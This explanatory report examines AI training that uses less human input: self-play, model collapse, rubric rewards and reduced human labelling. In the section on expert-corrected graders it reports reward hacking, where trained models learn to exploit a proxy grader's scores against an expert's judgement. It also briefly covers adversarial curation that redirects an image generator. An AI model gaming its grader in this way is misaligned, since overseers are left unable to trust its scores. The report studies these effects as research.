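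These results come from one small model and a narrow kind of exercise, so they don't yet support the researchers' conclusion that filtering matters more than rewards in self-play generally. But they may help explain R-Zero's decline. Running a program twice is a simple way to check whether it has a definite answer, and there is no equally simple test for a maths question in words. Tasks such as writing an essay or a business plan are even harder to check, because a good one may have no single right answer.

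Filtering prevented collapse but did not keep the model improving. The model learned quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly until about step 440, mostly by repeating stored exercises, and then stagnated. By then, fewer than 1% of the exercises it proposed were both valid and suitably difficult. Loosening the filter made matters worse. Pu and colleagues suggest planning the sequence of exercises better or occasionally supplying tasks from outside.

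### What problem-writers could still withhold

Experts might regain some leverage over these systems only by supplying tasks from outside. But the developer can also get new tasks from a different model, a collection of documents or a program that generates puzzles, and may need only a few if the model can produce its own variations on them, as AlphaProof did with Olympiad problems.

No one in these experiments rated an answer during training, so a strike by raters would have had no effect. The Qwen models, Python and the code published by Zhao and colleagues would also be hard to withhold, because they are freely available. The researchers decided which kinds of exercise the model could set, what the filter would accept and what earned a reward, and they could have redirected the training by changing any of these.

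It is uncertain how much this matters for the most capable models. The language models in these experiments had at most 14 billion parameters, and most gains were 5 to 15 points from a low starting level. A model that already solves nearly every contest problem may find it harder to invent exercises that teach it something. But Absolute Zero helped larger models more than smaller ones, and a stronger model should also be better at writing exercises.

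### Pretraining without human text

All these language models had already learned from an enormous amount of human writing. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) removed that writing too, starting with two networks whose parameters were random numbers. One network, the generator, writes programs in a tiny programming language in which every string of symbols runs. The programs output sequences of bytes, the units in which computers store text, images and sound. The other network, the learner, is trained to predict each next byte.

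The difficulty was deciding which programs to reward. The researchers first considered rewarding sequences the learner found hard to predict, but random bytes are the hardest to predict and teach nothing. They settled on rewarding sequences that continue what the learner has been learning. The reward depends on how closely a sequence would push the learner's parameters in the direction they have moved during the second half of training so far. In a simplified case with two parameters, suppose the first has increased by 3 and the second has not changed. A sequence that would increase the first by 2 earns 3 × 2 = 6, and one that would change only the second earns nothing. Random noise pushes in no consistent direction, so it should earn little.

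Within 512 rounds, the generator discovered programs that produce the Fibonacci numbers and other well-known sequences. Among 164 million programs drawn at random, the researchers found none that produced these sequences, except for simple arithmetic ones. The learner also became better at predicting English text, images, music and DNA, though it had never trained on any of them. It could infer from examples how to reverse a string or add two numbers.

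Improvement followed a regular curve as computing power increased. For text, the part of the error that training could remove shrank in proportion to C^(−0.123), where C is computing power, so ten times as much computing power removed about a quarter of it. That rate is similar to the rate for models that train on real text, but the error levels off at a higher value.

The models remained very weak in absolute terms. Guessing with no knowledge gives an error of 8 bits per byte, equivalent to choosing among 256 equally likely options. Versions of the learner with a million parameters reduced this to 5.34 bits on English text, or about 40 options. The largest model had fewer than 25 million parameters, while DeepSeek-V3-Base has 671 billion, more than 25,000 times as many. The models are far from able to hold a conversation, and Cowsik and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept.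 People also helped indirectly, because the researchers chose the training settings based on the error on real text and DNA.

A model trained in this way can learn to recognise repetition, nesting and counting, which occur in all kinds of data, but even with more computing power it would have no way to learn that Paris is the capital of France. Cowsik and colleagues accept that such facts have to come from contact with the world, and they do not expect self-play to replace natural data.

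Self-play may reduce how much natural data a model needs. In later training on real images, a model that had started with self-play needed 421 million bytes to reach its final level, while one that had started from random parameters needed 588 million. The comparison doesn't count the self-play itself, and the two models were close in quality by the end. If the saving holds for much larger models, developers will need less human writing to teach general patterns, but will still need it, or some other record of the world, to teach facts.

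## Model collapse: training on a model's own output

Developers teach models facts mostly with human writing from the web, but AI models now write some of the web's text. If models deteriorate when they learn from other models' text, developers will still need people to write. Writers might then have some control over AI improvement even if raters and problem-writers lose theirs.

Model collapse is the loss of quality and variety that occurs when developers repeatedly train new models on earlier models' output. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) brought the idea to a wide audience in *Nature* with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They concluded that indiscriminate training on AI output causes "irreversible defects" and that the rarest content disappears first.

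### Nine generations of a language model

The experiment used OPT-125m, a language model from Meta with 125 million parameters, and a collection of Wikipedia articles. The researchers measured performance by perplexity, which shows how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 34 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among 34 equally likely tokens. Fine-tuning OPT-125m on the articles lowered its perplexity on them from 115 to 34.

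The fine-tuned model then generated the training data for its successor. For each 64-token block of text, it generated the next 64 tokens, until the artificial dataset was as large as the original. The researchers trained the next model on that dataset, used it to generate another, and continued for nine generations. They ran the whole experiment five times.

Perplexity on real Wikipedia text rose by 20 to 28 points when the training data included none of the original articles. When the researchers included a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance fell only slightly, although these models also made twice as many passes through the data. Even the models trained only on artificial text predicted the articles much better than OPT-125m had before fine-tuning.

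The damage is easier to see in the models' text. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model wrote a slightly muddled continuation about Revival architecture. The ninth-generation model's continuation moved from architecture to a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Later models wrote more text that the first model would have rated very likely, and also some that it would never have written.

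### Where the errors come from

Shumailov and colleagues trace collapse to three kinds of error that build up over generations of models. The main one, statistical error, arises because each model sees only a finite sample, which can leave out rare things. For example, a word that makes up one in a thousand words has a 37% chance of not appearing in a random sample of 1,000. A model trained only on a sample without the word gets no evidence that it exists, so later models cannot learn the word from that model's output.

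A model may also be too simple for its data. If the data have two peaks, a single bell curve will put too much probability in the valley between them, however large the sample. Finally, the training procedure may fail to find the best version of the model, for example because its objective favours some solutions over others. A more flexible model can reduce these errors, but it can also learn the noise in its sample and pass it on to models trained on its output.

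### A bell curve that narrows

Statistical error can cause collapse by itself, as a short calculation shows. Suppose some quantity follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ² (the average squared distance from the mean). Draw n values, fit a new bell curve to them, draw n values from the new curve, and repeat. Maximum likelihood, a standard way of fitting, picks the curve under which the sample is most probable. That curve has the sample's own mean, m, and the variance

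s² = (1/n) · Σ (xᵢ − m)².

On average this is too small, because the values lie closer to their own centre than to μ. To see by how much, rewrite the sum as

Σ (xᵢ − m)² = Σ (xᵢ − μ)² − n(m − μ)².

The first term on the right has an expected value of nσ². The mean of n values has variance σ²/n, so the second term has an expected value of σ². The difference is (n − 1)σ², and dividing by n gives

E[s²] = (1 − 1/n) · σ².

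Each round multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/n, so (1 − 1/n)^t of it remains after t rounds. With n = 100, about 37% remains after 100 rounds. At that variance, and assuming the mean doesn't move, the share of values at least three original standard deviations from the centre falls from about 1 in 370 to less than 1 in a million. Larger samples slow the loss, and 99% of the variance remains after 100 rounds when n = 10,000.

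Most sequences fall below the 37% average, because a few that keep a wide spread by luck raise it. The median sequence keeps only about 13%. Shumailov and colleagues divide by n − 1 instead of n, which keeps the expected variance constant, but they prove that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) therefore defines collapse within a single sequence of models, because developers cannot afford to train many sequences and average them.

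### Adding to the data instead of replacing it

In this calculation, each round's data replaces all earlier data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares such replacement with accumulation, in which each model trains on the original data plus the output of all earlier models.

They pretrained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on 470 million tokens of simple children's stories, and had each model write a new set of the same size. Error rose over the generations when the new stories replaced the old ones in the training data, and an eighth-generation model wrote non-words such as "possibilitant". Error stayed level or fell if the new stories were added to the old ones instead. When stories were replaced, error rose faster if the models stuck more closely to likely words. OPT-125m had written its text with a method that searches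 for likely continuations, which may have sped up its decline.

Accumulation worked less well for pictures of faces. Error still rose, though much more slowly than under replacement, and the models stopped producing details such as glasses.

Linear regression shows why accumulation helps. Suppose an outcome is a weighted sum of d measurements plus random noise with variance σ². The first model estimates the weights from T real examples. It then generates T outcomes, with fresh noise, for the next model to learn from, and so on. After n rounds, the expected error beyond the unavoidable noise is

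replacement: σ²d / (T − d − 1) × n

accumulation: σ²d / (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²).

The sum in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Under accumulation, round i supplies only 1/i of the training data, so its noise shifts the weights 1/i as much and adds 1/i² as much to the squared error.

With 10 measurements, 111 examples per round and a noise variance of 1, the first model's error is 0.1. Later models have the following errors.

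| Training data | Error after 100 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Only the latest model's output | 10 | Grows in proportion to the number of rounds |
| Only the latest model's output, but more of it each round | 0.52 | Grows without limit, but ever more slowly |
| The original data and all models' output | 0.16 | Never exceeds 0.165 |

By the hundredth round, only 1% of the accumulated data is original, and nobody has added to that original data since the start. An old archive can therefore keep error from growing without bound in this setting, even if people stop writing. But it only limits the damage, and no later model in the regression is better than the first.

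### Eight meanings of collapse

Much of the dispute about how serious model collapse is comes from differing definitions of the term. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions. Some count any rise in error as collapse, some count only a rise without limit, and others are based on shrinking variety or the loss of rare content. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited it as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse. Researchers still had no general definition in December 2025, according to *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025).

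Schaeffer and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the accumulation study, object that replacement is unrealistic, because older internet data remains available after a model is trained. They also argue that the distance between the original curve and the latest one in the bell-curve proof grows without limit because the mean drifts, not because the curve narrows.

They also object that collapse would be slow. In a simple model of repeated sampling, the time until only one outcome is left is proportional to the amount of data multiplied by its entropy, a measure of variety. They estimate that, with about a quadrillion tokens of public text, people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of collapse. This is not very reassuring, because the calculation leaves out the errors that real language models make, and rare content disappears long before only one outcome is left.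 Schaeffer and colleagues also expect models to lose some rare content, often at the expense of minority groups, even if average performance does not decline.

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) gives a more pessimistic account. It reports that even a small share of synthetic data (data that a model produced) can cause collapse, that larger models are more prone to it, and that researchers generally consider it irreversible. Whether a small share is enough depends partly on which definition of collapse a study uses. DeepSeek-V3-Base had AI-written answers in its training data, but DeepSeek was still able to build R1 from it. A collapsed model may be unable to recover by training on its own output, but a developer that has kept its old data or an earlier copy of the model can go back to them.

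Keeping old data alongside model-generated data can also fail. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) studies analyses that first select a few relevant variables from thousands, using a dataset with measurements of 4,088 genes in 71 samples. If models generate the outcomes that guide the selection, a relevant gene can be dropped, and no later model can then use it. Keeping the old data prevents this only if the combined data still rank relevant genes above irrelevant ones. If the models' errors have reversed the ranking, a larger sample makes the wrong selection more certain.

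### Choosing which output to keep

Developers usually select from a model's output before they train on it, as DeepSeek did when it built R1. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines whether such selection prevents collapse. In the paper's theory, either a person or a better model can check the examples, and the check only has to accept or reject each one.

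They also used linear regression. The checker has a belief about the correct weights, θ_c, and accepts an example with measurements x and outcome y if

|y − x · θ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c.

The outcome must therefore be close to what the checker's belief predicts. A smaller r makes the checker stricter, and σ_c allows for noise. At first, the model improves if the checker is reasonably accurate, because the filter removes examples with large random errors. But each round also pulls the model towards θ_c. If the number of accepted examples keeps growing, the model ends up at θ_c, even if θ_c is wrong.

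Suppose the true value of a weight is 10, but the checker's estimate is 11. The model starts at 7 and moves halfway to 11 in each round. Its next estimates are 9, 10, 10.5 and 10.75, so its error falls from 3 to 1 to 0 and then climbs back towards 1. A developer who stopped measuring after two rounds would expect the method to keep working.

Yi and colleagues then tried selection on images of handwritten digits. They trained a generator on 500 real images, and a checker with access to 60,000 kept the most realistic tenth of what the generator produced. After 40 rounds, the best generator scored 21.17 on a measure of distance from real images, where lower is better, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained directly on all 60,000. The generator that started with 500 images had in effect learned from the others through the checker. Without a checker, the images deteriorated badly, and checkers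 with access to fewer real images brought smaller gains or made the generator worse.

In another test, a language model with 135 million parameters wrote summaries of news articles. A program compared them with existing reference summaries and kept the closest eighth for the next round of training. The model improved for several rounds and then levelled off, while a model trained on its own unfiltered summaries hardly changed. No person judged the summaries, but the program could not have chosen well without the references.

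### A checker that has seen too little

Selection can also cause the collapse it is supposed to prevent. For example, a hospital that checks artificial patient records against its own few patients may reject realistic records of diseases it has never treated. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) modelled this problem with bell curves and proved that if a developer keeps selecting the examples nearest to a fixed target, variety shrinks to zero even when the original data stay in the training set.

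They tested the idea on generated pictures of ten kinds of object and animal. When the selection program had only photographs of airplanes to compare with, the training set quickly lost its variety. In a less extreme test, ten organisations each held an uneven slice of the real photographs. After ten rounds, choosing pictures at random scored 106 on the measure that Yi and colleagues used for digits, where lower is better. Two standard selection methods did worse, at 115 and 116, and a third did slightly better, at 102. When the organisations combined information about their collections without exchanging the photographs, the score improved to 85 with one method and 71 with another.

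Narrow selection sometimes helped. It beat random choice for pictures of faces, perhaps because faces have so much in common, and it slowed collapse when each organisation's data was representative of the whole. The harm came from gaps in what the checker had seen, and a human checker with equally narrow experience could make the same mistakes.

### When users do the selecting

People often select AI output without intending to train a model. The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each request, and the user can ask for a larger version of the best one. The public dataset JourneyDB contains only pictures that users enlarged. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens when the next model trains on output selected this way in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*.

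They assume that users choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula from RLHF, extended to more than two options, with r(x) as the score that users implicitly give to picture x. If users choose among very many pictures, the next model's probability of producing x is close to

pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) · exp(r(x)) / Eₜ[exp(r)],

where Eₜ[exp(r)] is the average over the current model's pictures. Apart from a constant, t rounds multiply the original probability by exp(t · r(x)). RLHF leads to exactly the same result if the charge for drifting from the starting model, β, equals 1/t. Each further round of selection therefore has the effect of loosening the model's tie to its starting point.

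Suppose half of a model's pictures are landscapes and half are portraits, and landscapes score 1 point higher. After one round, 73% of the pictures are landscapes, and after five rounds over 99% are, even though the preference is mild. The shift is slower, but in the same direction, when each choice is among only four pictures. If the developer mixes in real data every round, the average score still rises, but the model keeps more of its original variety.

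Midjourney's users can thus do the same job as InstructGPT's raters, without pay or instructions. This gives them little bargaining power, since few can know which future model will train on their choices. The company that designs the options and whoever compiles the dataset decide which choices affect training.

Someone who tampers with the choices can also redirect the model. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) simulated this with an image generator. Under honest selection, the generator produced more and more of the kind of picture users preferred. Hostile selection disrupted this trend, and adding a limited amount of real data was not an adequate defence.

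### Does the theory require people?

Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers need "real human-produced data" wherever rare content matters. Their mathematics supports the more general claim that a model needs information from outside the loop. The bell-curve calculation would be the same if the original values were temperatures from a thermometer. In the accumulation experiments, the "real" data included children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, as well as molecular structures.

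*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) gives a more precise condition for collapse in networks of models that learn from one another. A model collapses if it receives data, even indirectly, from a model that has no stable source. A model trained entirely on synthetic data does not collapse if the data come from a stable model, so the proportion of human text in the training data is a poor guide to the risk of collapse.

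A program can be such a stable source, as Python was in self-play. Instruments can supply facts nobody has written down, such as the strength of a new alloy. But each source corrects errors only in what it measures. Running Python cannot verify a claim about last week's election, and a strength test cannot show whether the alloy's inventor explained it clearly.

Users' behaviour provides some of the information that programs and instruments miss. An AI company can record whether a programmer keeps the code a model suggested or whether a customer repeats a question. Shumailov and colleagues expect data about genuine interactions with AI systems to become more valuable as AI text spreads. People produce this data just by going about their work, and most would have to stop using the product to withhold it.

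People are hardest to replace as a source of training data when models are learning about people themselves. An archive from 2022 contains no slang from 2026, and a model cannot learn a language with few speakers well from a few old texts and its own imitations of them. If those speakers refused to provide more text, models would remain poor at the language, but they could still improve at mathematics, where a proof checker can correct them.

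It is too late for writers to withhold their older work from the leading AI companies, which, as Schaeffer and colleagues point out, have already collected it. Shumailov and colleagues expect a "first mover advantage", because a company that starts now finds a web full of AI text and no easy way to filter it out. Collapse would therefore do more to give established developers an advantage over newcomers than to give writers power over developers. The organisations with the most bargaining power over new data are those that hold a lot of it and can keep it private, such as publishers, hospitals, laboratories and the AI companies with the most users. A single writer who refused would withhold too little text to matter.

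## Tasks that no program can grade

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) points out that RLVR works only where there is a correct answer to compare with the model's. Many tasks that people want AI to do have no such answer.

Two excellent essays on the same question may share hardly a sentence, so comparing one with the other reveals little about the quality of either. A program can check whether the cases cited in legal advice exist, but not whether the advice suits a client who would rather settle than risk a trial. Similarly, a simulation can test whether a chair will bear a load, but not whether people will like the chair. The value of a research idea becomes clear only after someone has tried it, and nobody finds out what the rejected ideas would have produced.

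People can judge all of these, though slowly and with some disagreement. If AI improvement depends on human judgement anywhere, it should depend on it for these tasks.

### Turning criteria into a reward

DeepSeek's experts marked proofs against a rubric, and developers now use rubrics for much looser tasks. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions in medicine and science. They work at Scale AI, a company that sells training data. A stronger model wrote a separate rubric for each question, usually with seven or eight criteria, and another model judged whether an answer met each one. The reward is

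r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ,

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not.

One of their questions is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer is to give only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly is dangerous. The table shows a shortened version of the rubric, with the weights used in training, applied to two invented answers.

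| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 units | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Interprets the patient's test result | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Does not overlook the danger of overcorrection | 0.9 | No | Yes |
| **Score** | **3.9 in all** | **1.3 / 3.9 = 0.33** | **2.6 / 3.9 = 0.67** |

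The scores then go into GRPO, which compares 16 answers to the same question. Training would make answer B more likely relative to answer A. But a weighted sum can't disqualify an answer for a single mistake, so if most of the other answers scored below 0.33, training would also make answer A more likely, even though it recommends a dangerous dose.

Gunjal and colleagues got better results overall by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single mark from 1 to 10. The rubric's exact weights hardly mattered, since in one test the trained model scored 37.2% with them and 38.8% without.

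### Who writes the criteria

Gunjal and colleagues tested whether people need to write the rubrics. They used HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations for which doctors had written grading criteria. They trained the same model several times, giving the judge different guidance each time, and tested each version on conversations they had held back.

| What the judge had during training | Score on HealthBench |
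|---|---|
| Only the question and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by doctors | 34.8% |
| A rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The researchers conclude that expert guidance is crucial. Their results support a weaker claim, because rubrics that a model wrote without reference answers produced about three-quarters of the gain from the doctors' rubrics. When GPT-4o wrote the rubrics, also without references, the score was 34.2%, almost the same as with the doctors' rubrics. The final test did depend on doctors, who wrote its criteria, but a model applied them. That model, GPT-4o-mini, also gave the rewards during training, so some of the improvement may come from learning what GPT-4o-mini in particular scores highly.

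Criteria can also come from material that people have already published. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes QuRL, a system that extracts criteria for each question from web pages. Rubrics can help even where a verifier exists, for example by penalising a correct maths answer that rests on faulty reasoning.

### Updating a cheap grader with experts' comments

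People who write a rubric before training cannot anticipate everything the model will do. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) studies how to make the best use of experts who can judge outputs well but have time for only a few. A grader that is cheap to run scores every output, and the experts correct the grader at intervals.

In the first task, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote short stories of about 1,000 words on a given topic. In the second, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, read proposals for research on AI alignment (making AI systems behave as intended) and planned the best first experiment that would take about a week. In both tasks, the cheap grader, or proxy, started as a copy of the model in training.

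The "experts" were larger Claude models standing in for people. For each output they examined, they wrote a detailed critique and gave a score out of 100. This allowed Ye and Benton to measure what unlimited expert attention would achieve, by having the expert grade every output in a training run. Stories then improved by 39 points and research plans by 18. They report other methods by the share of this gain that they recover:

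share recovered = (score with the method − starting score) / (score with full expert grading − starting score).

For stories, recovering 80% therefore means an improvement of about 31 points.

Training against the proxy alone worked at first. But within a few hundred steps, the expert's scores began to fall while the proxy's kept rising, because the model was learning to raise its proxy scores in ways the expert disliked. Ye and Benton tried two ways of using the expert's comments to correct this.

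The lighter method changes only the proxy's instructions. The expert model compares its own critiques of ten outputs with the proxy's and writes a rubric that should bring the proxy's scores closer to its own. The researchers generate many such rubrics and keep the three whose scores best match the expert's on a separate sample. Training then runs in blocks of 50 steps, and after each block the expert grades 100 outputs. If the expert's scores have dropped significantly, training stops until the proxy has new rubrics based on the latest outputs.

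The more intensive method retrains the proxy to reproduce the expert's critiques and scores. It starts with thousands of critiques and adds thousands more every few hundred steps.

| Method | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy never updated | 8% of the gain | 39% |
| Proxy with updated rubrics | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert judgements | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Proxy retrained on critiques | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer, or all of it with 3 times fewer | All of it, with 10 times fewer |

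The rubrics helped with stories but not with research plans, where an uncorrected proxy did at least as well. Ye and Benton suggest that more intelligent models may benefit less from explicit grading instructions. In the lighter method, they used most of the expert judgements to choose rubrics and check whether training had gone wrong, rather than for the comments.

The expert's critiques taught the proxy more than the scores did. When Ye and Benton trained a proxy on scores alone, the story-writing model learned to exploit it within 200 steps of every update. A proxy trained on critiques alone did as well as one trained on both.

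The 50-fold reduction in grading for stories still left about 3,000 critiques. At 15 minutes each, these would take a person 750 hours, compared with 37,500 hours, or about 19 working years, for full grading. These figures assume that human experts would be as useful as Claude. Ye and Benton acknowledge that real experts' preferences are more complicated, and they ran each method only once or twice. The expert model also judged the final results, and no person confirmed that the stories were better, so the study shows how well a substitute grader can learn one model's preferences.

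### A few human labels among many AI labels

A developer can also divide the labelling between people and AI models. In RLTHF, a method from Microsoft, an AI model labels every pair of answers and people correct the labels most likely to be wrong. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, find those by training a reward model on the AI labels and then looking at the margin

r(answer the AI preferred) − r(answer the AI rejected).

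A large positive margin means that the label fits the general pattern of the data. If the margin is small or negative, the label is suspect, and people check a selection of the suspect labels. The researchers give human labels more weight by including each one four times in the next round of training, and they leave out many of the doubtful AI labels.

With human labels for 6% of a collection of conversations, the reward model's accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6%. On summaries, human labels for 7% raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. Without human labels, five rounds of the same process raised accuracy by less than one percentage point on either task.

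The assistants trained on these labels did slightly better than those trained on a full set of human labels. On the conversations, they beat a common baseline 58.1% of the time, compared with 55.7% for full human labelling and 52.5% when people labelled the same number of randomly chosen pairs. Another AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judged these comparisons.

The experiment probably overstates how sufficient 6% of the human labels would be. Xu and colleagues took the "human" labels from public datasets and first reversed 20–25% of them, because they conflicted with the predictions of a reward model trained on the complete set. This made the labels easy for a reward model to learn and gave each label some information from all the others. A team that started with only 6% of the raw human labels would not have these advantages.

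*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used a smaller share of human labels on a much larger scale. The team collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources, but human annotators worked only on the first stage, which covered about a million. AI models labelled part of that million too, so people labelled at most 2.5% of the total. In the second stage, AI models relabelled doubtful pairs after seeing similar pairs that people had judged. The best of the resulting reward models outperformed every earlier open reward model on all seven of the team's tests.

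Those few human judgements mattered a lot. In a trial of one round, filtering new data with AI models alone improved the reward model by 0.1 points, while human filtering improved it by 2.3. The annotators had help, though, and their work added less without it. When they saw only the conversation and the two answers, their work added 0.4 points. It added 1.1 when they also had an AI model's notes on what a good answer required, and 3.2 when they could use search engines and AI assistants as well. The experiment therefore supports human judgement with AI help more than human judgement alone. Liu and colleagues had not tried the strongest reasoning models of 2025 as labellers at full scale, and later models may need fewer human examples.

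### Training with no new human judgements

Two systems from 2026 try to do without people entirely. G-Zero, which Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, describe as free of any verifier or judge, relies on hints. A Proposer writes a request, such as for a travel plan or a poem, along with a hint about how to answer it well. A Generator answers without the hint, and the system measures how much less likely that answer becomes once the Generator has seen the hint:

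δ = average over the answer's tokens of log(p without the hint / p with the hint).

If a typical token has a probability of 0.5 without the hint and 0.4 with it, δ is about 0.22. A high δ earns the Proposer a high reward, since it suggests the hint contained something the Generator had missed. The Generator then answers again with the hint, and training makes it favour the new answer over the old one.

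This process does not check whether the hint is good advice, and a false hint can change what the Generator would write too. The researchers discard the pairs with the highest δ, partly because those hints may give away the answer. Their mathematical guarantee assumes that the hinted answer is usually better.

The gains were small. After two rounds, the average over seven measures rose from 33.95 to 35.43 for a Qwen model and from 42.77 to 43.90 for a Llama model. Six of the seven measures were maths contests and tests of following instructions, which a program can grade. Only AlpacaEval tested open-ended quality, using a larger Qwen model to compare answers to general requests. On that test the Llama model's score rose from 24.12 to 27.86, but the Qwen model's fell from 8.94 to 8.47.

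*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) does use a judge, but trains it along with the other models. Like R-Zero, it has a Challenger and a Solver, and it adds a Judge that scores each answer. The Solver gets more reward when its answers score well, and the Challenger gets more when they score badly. If the Judge stayed the same, the Solver's answers would eventually become too good for the Judge to tell apart.

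The researchers improve the Judge without human feedback by using pairs of answers in which one ought to be better because of how the system produced it. The Solver's answer should be better than the Challenger's, since only the Solver has practised answering. An answer assembled from the Solver's solutions to smaller parts of a task should also be better than the Solver's attempt at the whole task.

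These assumptions were not always right. When the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 compare the pairs, it rated the assembled answer better only 21% of the time in the first round. By Claude's ratings, the Judge was learning from many pairs in which the worse answer was labeled as better. The assembled answer's win rate rose above half by the fourth round and later reached about 70–80%. The Solver's answers beat the Challenger's throughout, although their win rate fell from 88% to about 66%.

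J-Zero improved for at least ten rounds, while G-Zero and R-Zero peaked after two in the same experiments. With a 4-billion-parameter model, J-Zero's average score rose from 44.9 to 54.4 on tests with checkable answers, and from 9.6 to 20.8 on three tests of open-ended work, including creative writing. An AI model normally judges the answers on these three tests. The researchers used the test scores to decide when to stop training, so the process relied on some outside information.

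The Judge began as Skywork-Reward-V2, the reward model that got much of its quality from human annotators. When Chu and colleagues kept this Judge fixed, the score on open-ended tests still rose to 16.4, a rise equal to about 60% of the full gain. J-Zero's "zero data" therefore means that nobody supplied new tasks or labels, but the system still relied on human preferences to learn what good writing is.

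### Fewer judgements, or none?

| System | New human judgements during training | Who or what judged the results |
|---|---|---|
| Ye and Benton's graders | None, but a Claude model supplied between a third and a fiftieth of the usual number in place of people | The same Claude model |
| RLTHF | 6–7% of pairs, taken from public datasets and altered | Held-out labels of the same kind, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
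| Skywork-Reward-V2 | At most 2.5% of pairs | Seven tests, including one of real users' preferences |
| G-Zero | None | Programs, and a Qwen model for open-ended requests |
| J-Zero | None, but its Judge had learned from earlier ones | Known answers, and AI judges for open-ended work |

The evidence that fewer judgements are enough is fairly strong, even allowing for the stand-ins and the altered labels. J-Zero also shows that small models can improve at open-ended tasks without new human judgements if the developer already has a good reward model. No one has tested whether they could do so without any human preferences, past or present. A convincing test would train the models using a judge that had never learned from human preferences, then have people read the results. AI judges alone would not be enough to evaluate them, because they may reward the same faults that training encouraged.

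If people stopped judging, progress on these tasks would probably slow rather than stop. Ye and Benton's uncorrected proxy still achieved part of the possible gain, more on research plans than on stories, though it needed some expert checks to show when to stop. The difference may mean that stronger models depend less on experts, but the comparison cannot establish this because the two models had different tasks.

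### More influence for each judgement

When developers use fewer judgements, each one affects more of the training. Xu and colleagues needed about one human label for every 17 pairs of conversations. In Ye and Benton's work on stories, rubrics each drawn from ten critiques could determine the scores of 3,200 new stories before the expert checked again. One expert, whether thoughtful, careless or malicious, can therefore shape a model far more than one of InstructGPT's raters could.

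Much of this influence belongs to the developer, who chooses the experts and decides what they see. In RLTHF, people mostly see cases where the reward model's output suggests that the AI's label may be wrong. They check less than 0.1% of the data where the reward model is confident that the label is right, so an error shared by both will probably go unnoticed. Skywork's annotators followed guidelines that an AI model had drafted for each example, although people edited some of them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that these guidelines make judgements more consistent but may leave out minority preferences.

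A refusal is also easier to overcome when a developer needs fewer judgements. A developer that needs 750 hours of work can look for a few replacements and pick people who share its views, while one that needs 37,500 hours has to accept a wider range of opinion. Needing fewer judgements gives experts more bargaining power only if few other people can do the job.

When the experts withdraw can matter too. Ye and Benton trained a fresh copy of the story-writing model and found that a proxy that had seen critiques only of the original model's stories could not recover the full gain, while proxies from the second and third rounds, which had also seen critiques of later stories, could. Experts who withdrew after the first round would leave the developer with an inadequate grader, but those who waited until the third would have little left to withhold for that task. A much stronger model would presumably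 write stories that the old critiques did not cover, and the developer might then need the experts again.

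## The market for expert judgement

Developers' spending on experts is a rough guide to how much they still need them, and it grew quickly in 2026. Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits professionals to produce training data, took in $614 million in the first half of the year, according to financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. That was 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of the $614 million came from companies that develop AI models, and Mercor has told investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

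Only some of this money pays people to rate answers, as InstructGPT's contractors did. Much of the rest pays people to write the tasks that models practise on and the criteria for grading the models' answers.

### From ratings to training environments

Data work used to need little expertise. In 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese report on the industry, Mercor's vice-president Chirag Mahapatra recalls workers sorting spam from other email and marking stop signs in photographs for self-driving cars. Then developers wanted people to compare answers for RLHF. Mercor's recruits now include people with doctorates from MIT and Harvard, who write solutions to problems and set the standards for grading them.

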